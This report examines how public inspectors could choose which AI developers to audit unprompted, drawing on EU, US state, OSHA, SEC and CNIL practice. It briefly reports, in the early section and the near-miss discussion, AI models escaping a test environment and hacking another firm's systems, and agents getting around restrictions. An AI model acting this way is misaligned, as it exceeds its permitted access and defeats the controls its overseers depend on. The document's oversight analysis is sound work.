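# How Inspectors Should Choose Which AI Developers to Audit Before Harm Occurs

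## What an unprompted inspection is and who may carry one out at an AI developer

Public authorities inspect firms in most industries where a mistake can hurt people outside the firm. Officials visit kitchens, mines, banks and chemical plants, read records, question staff and check whether the firm follows the law. Since 2 August 2026, officials in Brussels have held comparable powers over companies that build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, the models behind chatbots and AI agents. No inspectorate has the staff to examine every firm in depth, so each must choose which firms to inspect. The choice is hardest when nobody has complained and nothing has visibly gone wrong.

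An unprompted inspection is an examination of a firm that a public authority starts on its own initiative. A prompted inquiry responds to information from someone else, such as a customer's complaint, an employee's report of misconduct or the firm's own report of an accident. The two differ only in how they start, so an inspector can announce an unprompted inspection weeks ahead or arrive without warning after a complaint.

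The words "about the firm" mean that an inspection can be unprompted even if an incident at another firm suggested it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that two models of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had broken out of a test environment and hacked into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An investigation of OpenAI over that break-in would be a prompted inquiry. If the same inspector then examined a second developer, about which nobody had reported anything, to learn whether its test environments had the same weakness, that would be an unprompted inspection. The words "public authority" exclude examinations by private or non-profit bodies, which are third-party audits even where a law obliges the firm to hire the auditor.

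Complaints work well where the people at risk can see the danger, as when a diner gets food poisoning. An AI developer's customers see only the finished product. They learn little about how the firm guards its model weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), which safety tests it skipped, or how it uses unreleased models in-house. Employees do see these things, but an inspectorate that waits for them to come forward finds only the dangers that an insider has both recognised and decided to report. The main argument against unprompted inspections is that many find nothing wrong, and each takes time from cases where somebody already has evidence.

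### The steps of a selection

In any industry, an inspector who chooses firms without a prompt needs a selection list, which is the list of firms to choose from. A firm that is not on it cannot be chosen, however dangerous it is. Restaurant inspectors can use a register of licences. AI developers mostly need no licence, so legislators have so far used thresholds to define the list. A company is on it if it used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, and sometimes only if its revenue is also large enough.

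The inspector also holds information on each listed firm, which may include documents the firm has filed or published, earlier findings, reported incidents, or simple facts such as size and age. An indicator is a measurable fact that an inspector takes as a sign of risk.

Then the inspector needs a rule for choosing firms from the list using the information. The inspector can combine indicators into a risk score and start with the highest-scoring firm, put the same questions to all or many firms of one kind (a sector sweep), or draw lots. The authority can also assign a permanent team to watch each leading firm all the time, which largely removes the need to choose. Following a hunch is also a rule, but outsiders cannot check it.

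The visit comes last, and at an AI developer the inspector may never enter a building, because much of what there is to inspect is a model. Officials can test a model over a network connection if the developer is legally required to give them access, which varies by jurisdiction.

### The European Union

In the EU, the inspector for companies that develop AI models is the AI Office in Brussels, part of the European Commission. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Office enforces the AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models and for AI systems that those providers build on their own models. National authorities handle most other AI systems.

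The Act covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. It adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to carry this risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps by a computer. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, the Office therefore could not evaluate a model that a developer has only used in its own laboratory, although that may well be the company's most capable model.

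Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Office can demand documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate the model itself for two reasons. It can check whether a provider complies with the Act, but only if the information from Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel". The panel is a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, and a qualified alert is its formal warning.

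Whether this amounts to a power of unprompted inspection depends largely on the words "in particular". An alert about a model is a kind of tip-off, so if the legislators had written "only following", every evaluation on the second ground would be prompted. The words "in particular" make an alert the leading case but not a condition. A developer could still argue that an evaluation without an alert needs special justification, and it would have some basis for this because the Office must give the purpose and reasons of any request for access. The first ground also leaves room for unprompted inspection, since the Office can ask for documents on its own initiative, find them inadequate and then test the model without anyone having complained.

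A developer will usually know that an evaluation is coming. Before an evaluation, the Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit. Its request for access must set a time limit and mention the fines for refusal. It may also open a "structured dialogue" first, in which the provider explains its internal tests and safeguards.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, the Commission can demand access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. This access can include inspecting and changing the state of the system while it runs, and can cover every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also make sure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

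One clause lets the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it. This is presumably because a provider that could read the evaluators' questions would learn what they were looking for, and could adjust the model or its own answers to the next request accordingly. Logging does not stop by default, so the clause's value depends on whether officials remember to use it and can check that the logging has stopped.

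The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with that provider or any other over at least the preceding 12 months. The provider can object in writing if it thinks an expert fails the Act's criteria. Under the regulation, the Commission may also receive information in real time or nearly so, which would suit permanent oversight better than a single visit.

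Another provision lets the Commission use its powers to request information and evaluate models before it opens formal proceedings against a provider. This matters for unprompted inspection because the Commission can use an evaluation to find out whether it has a case.

The regulation has no procedure for choosing which models to evaluate, though it has one for choosing experts, with an open call and selection criteria, an optional standing list, and direct appointment for members of the scientific panel. This is probably not an oversight by the drafters, since Article 92 required the Commission only to set out the arrangements for evaluations and for choosing experts. The Commission's announcement of the start of enforcement also contains no criteria for the Office's own choices. It introduces a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models,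 all of which serve prompted inquiries. If the Office has an internal order of priorities, none of these texts sets it out.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The percentage sets the limit for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also cut a firm off from the EU market, according to *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026). It reserves the right to interview a company's staff during an investigation.

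Staffing limits the use of these powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that will use the new powers over frontier models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for that unit and the regulation and compliance unit, with about 40 more posts to come during 2027. McNeil's figure of 38 additional staff may well refer to the same recruitment, in which case the new staff will arrive slowly. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office is badly under-resourced, citing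 a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that it have at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Office. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the federal government has opposed state attempts to regulate the most advanced models. Three states have passed laws anyway. California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and its final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

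All three use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is ten times the European figure, and the count includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, confirms that New York took both numbers from California.

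The second threshold, revenue, has a large effect on any selection list. Most of the heavier duties fall only on large frontier developers, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. A well-funded young company with little revenue can train a model above 10^26 operations and owe the state little more than a basic report on each model it releases and notice of serious incidents. Revenue is at best a loose proxy for how much harm a firm's model could do, though it does measure how much regulation the firm can afford. Both thresholds also give developers just below them a reason to stay there.

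The laws differ more in their deadlines and penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the state's terms, which are the mildest.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing with the state: 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit: 1 January 2028 |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
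| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, by a third party |
| Power of the state to inspect | No | No | No |
| Source | Future of Privacy Forum | New York State Senate | Illinois General Assembly |

For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, with revenue of just over $500 million, a first violation costs at most about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. For the largest companies, the share is negligible.

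The second-to-last row matters most here. None of the three laws lets officials enter a developer's offices, question its staff or test its models. New York gives the work to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which has experience with inspections because it also examines banks and insurers. The office will receive filings, incident reports and, usually every three months, the summaries on internal use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad. But the rules that the Act mentions concern further reports and publications, so it is doubtful that the office could give itself a right of inspection by rule. An attorney general can still subpoena documents under other statutes, though normally only once there is a suspicion.

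This leaves a gap in enforcement. A large developer breaks New York's law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, but the office has no right to inspect developers, so it would have to learn of the failure from an incident report, an insider, or the developer's own summaries.

New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts, and each state must publish a list of those that have filed. Inspectors could choose from a state's list if its legislature added a power to inspect. The developers also share the cost of administering the law. It is less settled which developers California's law covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, includes "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices the state is making as implementation begins.

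Illinois comes closest to an inspection. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. No other US jurisdiction imposes this duty (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The state then receives the report with the developer's redactions. Nobody has to choose which firms to examine, since every large frontier developer is audited every year, but each developer picks its own auditor.

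Supporters of these laws would answer that regulation should not begin with inspection. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three states for the American Enterprise Institute, describes oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. It defends compulsory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Ziosi and colleagues go further. They want companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and government bodies to verify the claims. The disagreement with advocates of inspection is partly about what should come first and partly about whether a state can verify much from documents the developer wrote, which the Illinois legislature seems to have doubted.

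### An invented example

A numerical example makes it easier to compare the ways of choosing. Suppose a jurisdiction has 40 AI developers, 6 of them at the frontier. Two of the 40 have a hidden dangerous practice, such as skipping safety tests that they claim in public to have run. The inspectorate can carry out 10 full inspections a year, and it does not know which two firms are dangerous or whether they are among the six. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that a full inspection always uncovers the practice if it is there, although real inspections would sometimes miss it. The figures are invented and are not estimates of how common dangerous practices are.

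The capacity of ten is not unreasonable. If a full evaluation took four people a year (also an assumption), the 36 people in the AI Office's unit could complete nine a year.

An inspectorate that made 10 inspections a year and took 40 firms in turn would reach each firm once every four years. If it inspected all six frontier developers every year, it would have four inspections left for the other 34 firms, and each of those could expect a visit about once every eight and a half years.

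The difficulty of choosing depends on how many firms are on the list. Under thresholds like those of New York and Illinois, the list would include at most six firms. An inspectorate with ten inspections could visit all of them each year without having to choose, but it would have no way to reach a dangerous firm among the other 34. Under a list like the EU's, which includes every provider of a general-purpose model, all 40 could be on it. Thirty would then go without a visit each year, and an inspector who picked ten at random would find an average of 0.5 dangerous firms a year (10 × 2/40), or one every two years. A method that uses information about the firms has to find more than that to justify collecting the information.

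## The case for inspecting the highest-scoring developers first

Regulators who try to do better than chance mostly use risk-based regulation, which means choosing which firms to inspect by estimating how much harm each could cause. Supporters point out that inspectors are few and that a small share of firms causes much of the harm. An inspectorate that visits every firm equally often will therefore spend most of its time at firms that were never likely to hurt anyone. Supporters conclude that inspectors should start with the firms where the probability of harm multiplied by its severity is greatest.

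The best-known version of this argument is in *Reducing Administrative Burdens* (2005) by Philip Hampton, a businessman whom the UK Treasury had asked to study the burden of regulation. British regulators were then carrying out about three million inspections a year. Hampton proposed that "no inspection should take place without a reason", and that the main reason should be high risk. This was partly to spare careful firms the working time they lose to needless visits. He also wanted outsiders to be able to scrutinise the risk assessments, and every inspectorate to keep a small element of random inspection.

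The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) similarly recommends, in *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections* (2014), that the frequency of inspections and the number of staff assigned to them be proportional to the level of risk.

In *The Regulatory Craft* (2000), Malcolm Sparrow, a Harvard professor and former British police detective, advises regulators to pick important problems and fix them, which means starting from the harm instead of the firm. An AI inspectorate following this advice would first name a danger, such as the theft of model weights, and then look for where it is concentrated. That might be in one careless developer, or it might be in a piece of software that five developers share, which a ranking of firms would not reveal.

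Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity, and severity is often easier to estimate. In the invented jurisdiction, each of the 40 developers has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous. Suppose a dangerous practice would cause 100 units of harm at any of the 6 frontier developers and 5 units anywhere else. The expected harm across all 40 firms is then 38.5 units. Ten random inspections would prevent a quarter of it, about 9.6 units, while inspecting the six frontier developers and four others would prevent 31 units.

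Both methods find an average of 0.5 dangerous firms a year, because the inspectors knew nothing about which firms were careless. The whole gain comes from knowing where carelessness would do the most damage. The gain would shrink if the two severities were closer together or if frontier inspections took longer. If each frontier inspection took twice as long as an ordinary one, the inspectors could visit five frontier developers and nobody else, which would prevent 25 units of harm.

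### Injury rates in American workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law, uses one number to choose most of its targets. Its directive *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025), in force since 20 May 2025, sets out its main programme of planned inspections for non-construction workplaces with 20 or more employees.

The programme begins with a form. Employers whom the reporting rule covers send OSHA a yearly summary of the injuries and illnesses at each workplace, and the current directive uses the summaries for 2021 to 2023. OSHA compares workplaces by their DART rate. The letters stand for "days away, restricted or transferred", and a DART case is one in which the injured or ill employee missed work, could do only some of the usual tasks, or had to move to another job. The standard formula is:

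DART rate = (number of DART cases × 200,000) ÷ hours worked by all employees

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. A hypothetical warehouse with six DART cases and 150 full-time employees, who together work 300,000 hours, has a rate of 6 × 200,000 ÷ 300,000 = 4.0, or four serious cases that year for every 100 full-time employees. The rate is less reliable for small workplaces. A workshop with 20 full-time employees reaches 5.0 with a single case and falls back to zero if it has none the next year.

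OSHA then draws up four lists.

| List | Which workplaces | Random sample? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High rates | DART rate for 2023 above a set level | No | Send inspectors where injuries are most frequent |
| Rising rates | At least twice the private-sector average in 2022, and rising each year from 2021 to 2023 | No | Find workplaces that are getting worse |
| Low rates | Low DART rate for 2023 | Yes | Check that employers' data are accurate |
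| Non-reporters | No summary for 2023 | Yes | Discourage employers from withholding data to avoid inspection |

For the high-rate list, OSHA sets one cutoff for manufacturing and another for everything else, because average rates differ widely between industries. With a single cutoff, one of the two groups could fill most of the list.

The two random lists protect the data that the other two lists depend on. An employer can have a low rate because the workplace is safe or because someone left injuries off the form, and inspectors can't tell which from the rate alone. OSHA's *US Department of Labor updates inspection program* (2025), which announced the directive, describes the low-rate group as workplaces with rates "markedly below industry averages". Most of them are presumably safe, so inspecting them all would waste the effort that scoring is supposed to save. A sample is enough to test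 the data, and it leaves every employer on the list with some chance of a visit. The sample of non-reporters has a similar purpose, because without it an employer with a bad record would do best to send nothing.

A second random selection happens when a local office plans its visits. The office must use OSHA's software, which picks 5 to 50 workplaces at random from the office's inspection list. The office can visit them in any order but must open an inspection at every one before it starts on a new batch. The workplace with the worst rate in the district therefore has no priority over the others on the list. OSHA probably accepts this loss of precision to stop local officials from singling out particular employers.

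Local OSHA offices remove from the list any workplace that had a comprehensive inspection in the previous 36 months or belongs to OSHA's voluntary programmes for employers with good safety systems. These exemptions don't apply to employers in the agency's programme for severe violators. Complaints and accidents normally take priority over the list. Currie, Watson and Trowbridge point out in *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance on Site-Specific Targeting Inspections* that planned inspections are comprehensive, while an inspector who responds to a complaint or accident tailors the visit to that event.

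OSHA reports 652 inspections under the programme between 7 April 2023 and 12 December 2024, or a little under 400 a year. Inspectors found violations more often, and more of them per visit, than in the agency's other planned inspections outside construction, but they found about the same number of serious violations per visit. OSHA concluded that the programme works. The comparison is a hard test in one respect, because many of the other inspections also target dangerous industries and hazards. Still, the result for serious violations is disappointing if the aim is to find the worst dangers.

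The data are also old. The directive runs until May 2027 unless OSHA replaces it, so an inspector could arrive that spring because of injuries in 2023. The delay matters less for a warehouse, which may still have the same loading dock, than it would for an AI developer, whose 2023 models are long out of date.

### Ranking investment advisers without an accident count

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has no equivalent of the DART rate. Nobody files a yearly count of the clients an investment adviser has misled, and the clients may not know they were misled. In this respect, an AI inspectorate would be more like the SEC than OSHA.

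The SEC's Division of Examinations compares advisers on many facts at once. SEC's *Risk Alert* (2023) announced a description of the method, which the division uses both to choose advisers and to decide what to examine when it gets there. According to BCLP's *SEC staff provides guidance on investment adviser examinations*, a law firm's summary, the staff review advisers' regulatory filings, including Form ADV, in which advisers describe their business, and Form PF, in which advisers to private funds report on those funds. They also consider eleven factors specific to each firm, which Advisorpedia's *SEC Risk Alert Provides Info on Examination Selection Process* lists in full:

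- The firm's record: findings from earlier examinations, concerns about supervision, and its history of disclosures.
- Its present situation: conflicts of interest, the time since it registered or last had an examination, changes of leadership, signs of financial stress, and access to clients' assets.
- Information from others: tips and complaints, media reports, and data from commercial services.

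Some of these factors are prompts in the sense used here, so the SEC's selections mix prompted and unprompted cases. The SEC discloses the factors but not their weights, so an adviser can see why a change of chief executive might attract attention but cannot work out its own rank.

The method reaches a small share of the industry. *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026), a blog post that takes its figures from the SEC's budget request, reports that the SEC examined 14 percent of investment advisers in fiscal 2024 and 13 percent in 2025. The SEC estimates 9 percent for 2026 and 11 percent for 2027. At 11 percent, it would examine about 1,800 of the more than 16,300 advisers each year, and the average adviser could expect an examination every nine years. These figures include examinations prompted by tips, so the share of unprompted ones is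 lower.

Fewer staff are part of the explanation. The budget shows 1,066 full-time posts in the division for fiscal 2025 and 942 for 2026, while the number of advisers has kept growing. Morgan Lewis (2025), a law firm, expected the SEC to respond with more examinations by correspondence. A regulator in this position depends more on its ranking each year, because it visits fewer low-ranked firms and so has fewer chances to discover that it ranked them wrongly.

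A ranking also has little effect if managers reward something else. In a 2024 review of how the division planned its examinations of broker-dealers, the SEC's inspector general found its measures too focused on numerical targets, which may have unintentionally drawn staff away from risk. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Statement on the SEC's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025) repeats that finding and recalls a recommendation to another SEC division, which reviews companies' filings, that staff record why they choose to review an annual report when the law does not require it. An AI inspectorate with a target of ten inspections a year would be similarly tempted to choose ten small developers with simple models.

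The SEC publishes its examiners' priorities each year. *2026 SEC Division of Examinations Priorities*, by Snyder, Chandrasekhar and Paul, lists cybersecurity, recently registered advisers, and the accuracy of firms' claims about their use of AI among the priorities for fiscal 2026. Crypto assets were missing for the first time since 2018, which the three lawyers read as a sign of the new administration's support for the industry. Priorities can change in this way even when the danger has not, so a published list of risks can also reflect politics.

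The SEC's newest list of exam priorities dates from 23 October 2026 and covers fiscal 2027. The SEC (2026) oversees more than 34,000 registered firms of all kinds, and its listed concerns include private credit, complex products sold to ordinary investors, and "super intelligence", which here means ordinary AI. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use that term. The SEC adds that the list is not exhaustive and that its focus may shift during the year. Publishing subjects but not weights or names lets every firm, including those that no examiner will visit, check its own practices on the listed subjects, but firms may neglect whatever is not on the list.

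Firms also have a new guide to examinations, the handbook that the division released on 1 October 2026. It covers examinations from the first request for information to the letter listing deficiencies, according to WilmerHale's *New Handbook, Familiar Playbook* (2026). Bureaucracy Times notes that the handbook's selection factors include a firm's examination history, tips, time since registration and news reports.

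### Candidate indicators for AI developers

An AI inspectorate could start with six indicators. No regulator has adopted this set. It is based on what existing laws require developers to measure or publish, and on the kinds of facts the SEC uses.

| Indicator | What it might show | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Roughly how capable the model is | The developer; its cloud provider, if it rents computers; the European Commission, for models that the developer has notified as above the EU threshold |
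| Results of capability tests | Whether the model could help with a cyberattack, for example, or act against its operators' instructions | The developer and any outside testers; the public, for results that the developer publishes |
| Internal use of unreleased models | How far the firm relies on models that no outsider has examined | The developer; US states, in summaries from large frontier developers |
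| Security level | How hard it would be to steal the model weights | The developer and any security firm it hires |
| Changes to the safety framework | Whether the firm has loosened its own commitments | Anyone, once the developer publishes the new version |
| Safety staffing | Whether the firm has enough people to find its own mistakes | The developer; outsiders can make rough estimates from professional profiles and news of departures |

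The first two indicators mainly concern severity. Security, framework changes and staffing mainly concern probability, and internal use concerns both. Severity is also easier to measure here, because training compute is a single number that legislators have already defined, while a security level requires judgement. RAND, a US research institute, proposed a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024, but an inspector would still need access to a developer's systems to rate its security on that scale.

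Each indicator can mislead. Compute measures the size of a training run, so it may understate the danger from a firm that copies another model's abilities with little compute. A change to a safety framework could make it stricter, so someone has to read both versions. A large safety team may have no authority to delay a release. Changes of leadership and the time since the last inspection, two of the SEC's factors, would be easy to add. The SEC's first factor, findings from earlier examinations, will take years to become useful because the AI Office began enforcing its rules only in August 2026.

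The AI Office could collect data on most of the table's indicators if it asked, except perhaps on models that a firm uses only in-house. New York's office has no general right to ask about security or staffing, so its scores would depend largely on what developers must file or choose to publish.

Inspectors would also need a rule for missing answers. If a blank counts as zero, the easiest way for a developer to get a low score is to leave questions unanswered. OSHA's treatment of non-reporters suggests two alternatives. Inspectors could give a blank the highest score for that indicator, or put all developers that leave blanks on a separate list and inspect a sample of them.

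### Scoring four invented developers

Suppose an inspectorate scores four developers from 0 (no concern) to 5 (serious concern) on each of the six indicators. A 5 for security means weak security, and a 5 for staffing means too few safety staff. All names and scores are invented.

| Indicator | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Capability tests | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
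| Internal use of unreleased models | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Subtotal: possible harm** | **15** | **11** | **5** | **3** |
| Security | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Framework changes | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety staffing | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| **Subtotal: weak safeguards** | **3** | **8** | **12** | **5** |

Alder has the most powerful models and looks after them well. Cedar has much weaker models, but it has loosened its framework and guards its weights badly. Birch is fairly advanced and fairly careless, and Elm is small. For simplicity, internal use counts only toward possible harm in this example.

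The inspectorate now has to choose weights, and with them the order of its visits.

| Method | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm | Order of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All indicators count equally | 18 | 19 | 17 | 8 | Birch, Alder, Cedar, Elm |
| Possible harm counts three times | 48 | 41 | 27 | 14 | Alder, Birch, Cedar, Elm |
| Weak safeguards count three times | 24 | 35 | 41 | 18 | Cedar, Birch, Alder, Elm |
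| Possible harm multiplied by weak safeguards | 45 | 88 | 60 | 15 | Birch, Cedar, Alder, Elm |

The methods put three different developers first, although the facts are the same. The fourth method is closest to the principle of probability times severity, and it moves Alder to third place because strong safeguards reduce the whole product. Adding the subtotals instead lets a firm with very powerful models rank high however careful it is. But multiplying treats a score of 4 as twice as bad as a score of 2, and the people who assigned the scores probably meant only that 4 was worse.

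Equal weights are not neutral either. Training compute and capability tests largely measure the same thing, so counting each once gives capability double weight.

A supporter of scoring could answer that the methods disagree only about the second place. If the inspectorate can visit two of the four developers, it visits Birch under every method and Elm under none. The inspectors could choose between Alder and Cedar by argument or by lot. Ranking the firms under several sets of weights takes little effort and shows which positions depend on opinion. In this example, there is a real disagreement about whether a careful developer with a very dangerous model should be visited before a careless one with a weaker model.

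Scores are less useful when there are few candidates to inspect. OSHA and the SEC rank thousands of workplaces and firms, whereas the invented inspectorate can visit all six frontier developers without ranking them. A score could still help it choose among the other 34 developers, or decide which parts of each frontier developer to examine most closely, as the SEC does when it uses risk to set the scope of an examination.

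### The missing injury rate

Critics of the method object that AI has nothing like an injury rate. OSHA can compare warehouses because injuries are common, employers record them under the same definitions, and injuries can be measured against hours worked. The harms that worry AI regulators most, such as an attack on essential infrastructure with a stolen model, are too rare to produce a rate for any one firm. Suppose that six frontier developers went three years without a catastrophe. At 95 percent confidence, those 18 developer-years would still be consistent with a yearly risk of up to about 15 percent for each developer. That record would be weak evidence that the industry is safe, and it would give no basis for ranking the six firms.

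Without a rate to rank by, AI inspectors also have to choose weights. OSHA needs no weights because its ranking uses a single rate. The SEC can at least compare its factors with what examiners found at thousands of firms. In AI, whether to give triple weight to possible harm or to weak safeguards is a matter of judgement, because there are almost no outcomes to test either choice against.

Defenders of risk scores reply that inspectors can count smaller events that precede or resemble disasters. These include near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, and process failures, which are breaches of a safety routine, whether or not anything followed from them. Oil refineries and chemical plants already do this. The American Petroleum Institute's standard RP 754 sorts safety events into four tiers, from major releases of dangerous material down to lapses in routine such as overdue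 equipment checks. Lapses are far more frequent than explosions, so a plant can track its rate of lapses from year to year. Sparrow's *The Character of Harms* (2008) similarly recommends that regulators identify and work on the conditions that lead to catastrophes, which are too rare to manage by counting them.

Developers could report comparable events. OpenAI's models caused an actual incident when they left their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. It would have been a near miss if they had left the test environment but reached no one else's computers. Releasing a model before finishing the tests that the firm's own framework requires would be a process failure. Inspectors could also calculate a rate in the same way as the DART rate. If a developer's AI agents got around a restriction 12 times in 3 million hours of operation, its rate would be 4 per million hours (these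 figures are also invented).

The reply is convincing but leaves three difficulties. First, most near misses and process failures would be too minor to count as critical safety incidents under the three US state laws, so an inspectorate would need new rules requiring developers to report them under a common definition. Second, models change quickly, and last year's rate may describe a model that the firm has since withdrawn. Third, and hardest, a developer with good monitoring will record more near misses than one that hardly looks, and would receive a worse score for it. OSHA's sample of low-rate workplaces is one remedy. With only six frontier developers, an AI inspectorate could instead visit every one that reported far fewer near misses than the others, and begin by checking how each firm detects them. Even an accurate count would be useful for choosing firms only if near misses precede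 disasters in AI, and the analogy with refineries is not enough evidence of that.

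## The case for questioning a whole group of developers at once

Inspectors can only score developers on facts they already have, but the most useful facts, such as how well a firm guards its model weights or how often its agents get around a restriction, are held inside the firms. One way to collect them is a sector sweep, in which the regulator picks a subject instead of a firm and examines it across the group through questionnaires, document requests, short visits or product tests.

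Supporters first argue that inspectors learn more when they can compare developers' answers. Suppose an inspectorate asks the six frontier developers in the invented jurisdiction how many days they left between finishing safety tests on their newest model and releasing it. Five give figures between 15 and 30, and the sixth says two. No rule sets a minimum, so an inspector who had visited only the sixth firm might have noticed nothing odd. If all six had said two, the haste would be industry-wide, and guidance or a new rule would do more good than visiting any one firm.

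A regulator can also run a sweep without suspecting any firm. When an inspector visits one firm alone, its investors may wonder what it did, but sending the same letter to every competitor doesn't single anyone out. The regulator doesn't have to defend a ranking at this stage either, so it avoids disputes over which weights to use. In the scoring example, different weights put three different developers first. A sweep also reaches firms that a ranking by severity neglects, since all 40 invented developers could receive the questions, including the 34 outside the frontier.

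### Yearly themes in data protection

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, combines sweeps with other work. According to its *Annual report* (2026), its checks start from complaints and other reports, from current events, or from priority themes it sets for the year. Checks under a theme are normally unprompted, and so are checks that follow an event in the news but look at firms other than the one involved.

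The CNIL received a record 20,150 complaints in 2025 and carried out 323 investigations, so complaints alone could have taken up all its inspection time many times over. Setting themes lets it reserve some time for subjects that people rarely complain about because they cannot see the problem. In 2024, the themes included children's data online and the data that shops collect through loyalty programmes and digital receipts. Themes have usually accounted for about 30 percent of the CNIL's checks.

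The 2025 investigations and other procedures led to 259 corrective measures, including 83 sanctions. Fines totaled nearly €487 million, mostly from two large cases. These figures combine all three kinds of check, so they can't be used to tell whether checks chosen by theme find more or fewer violations than checks prompted by complaints.

For 2026, the CNIL decided to devote half of its checks and enforcement actions to data security, up from about a third of checks in 2025. If it carries out as many investigations as in 2025, half would be about 160. Organisations had notified it of 6,167 data breaches in 2025, half of them caused by hacking. The CNIL will choose among organisations that have had a breach, organisations that people have complained about, and organisations in sectors that handle a lot of data, especially sensitive data such as bank details or people's locations. Only checks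 on the last group are unprompted, and the CNIL has not set a share for each group. A regulator that announces a theme can therefore still direct many of its checks at firms that somebody has already reported.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, runs a larger version. Each year since 2022 it has chosen one subject, and any authority can take part. The subjects so far have been public bodies' use of cloud services, the position of data protection officers, people's right to see their data, their right to have it erased and, for 2026, the duty to tell people how an organisation uses their data. Each authority decides whether to send a fact-finding questionnaire or open formal investigations. The Board then publishes a joint report. In the 2024 round, 32 authorities questioned 1,185 organisations about people's right to see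 their data.

A small authority could not have made that comparison on its own. The same reasoning applies to California, New York and Illinois, whose laws cover largely the same few developers. If the three states agreed on one set of questions, each developer would have to write only one set of answers, and officials could check them against the filings in all three. The states would first need a general power to question developers, which New York's office, for one, lacks.

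### Hot workplaces and financial advice

Regulators can also conduct a sweep through site visits. OSHA runs emphasis programmes, which direct inspectors to one hazard or industry for a set period. It began a national programme on heat in April 2022 and revised it in April 2026. The original version listed more than 70 industries, including farming and construction. When the National Weather Service issued a heat warning or advisory for an area, inspectors there visited workplaces in those industries.

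OSHA's heat programme uses the weather to choose workplaces to inspect, whereas its main programme uses the injury rate. A roofing company with no past cases of heatstroke would have a low DART rate and no place on the high-rate list, yet its workers are still in danger on a hot day. OSHA needs to know only the company's trade and location. An AI inspectorate could use a similar trigger. For example, it might check every developer that has begun to give its agents access to the open internet, because the new practice creates the danger whatever the firm's record.

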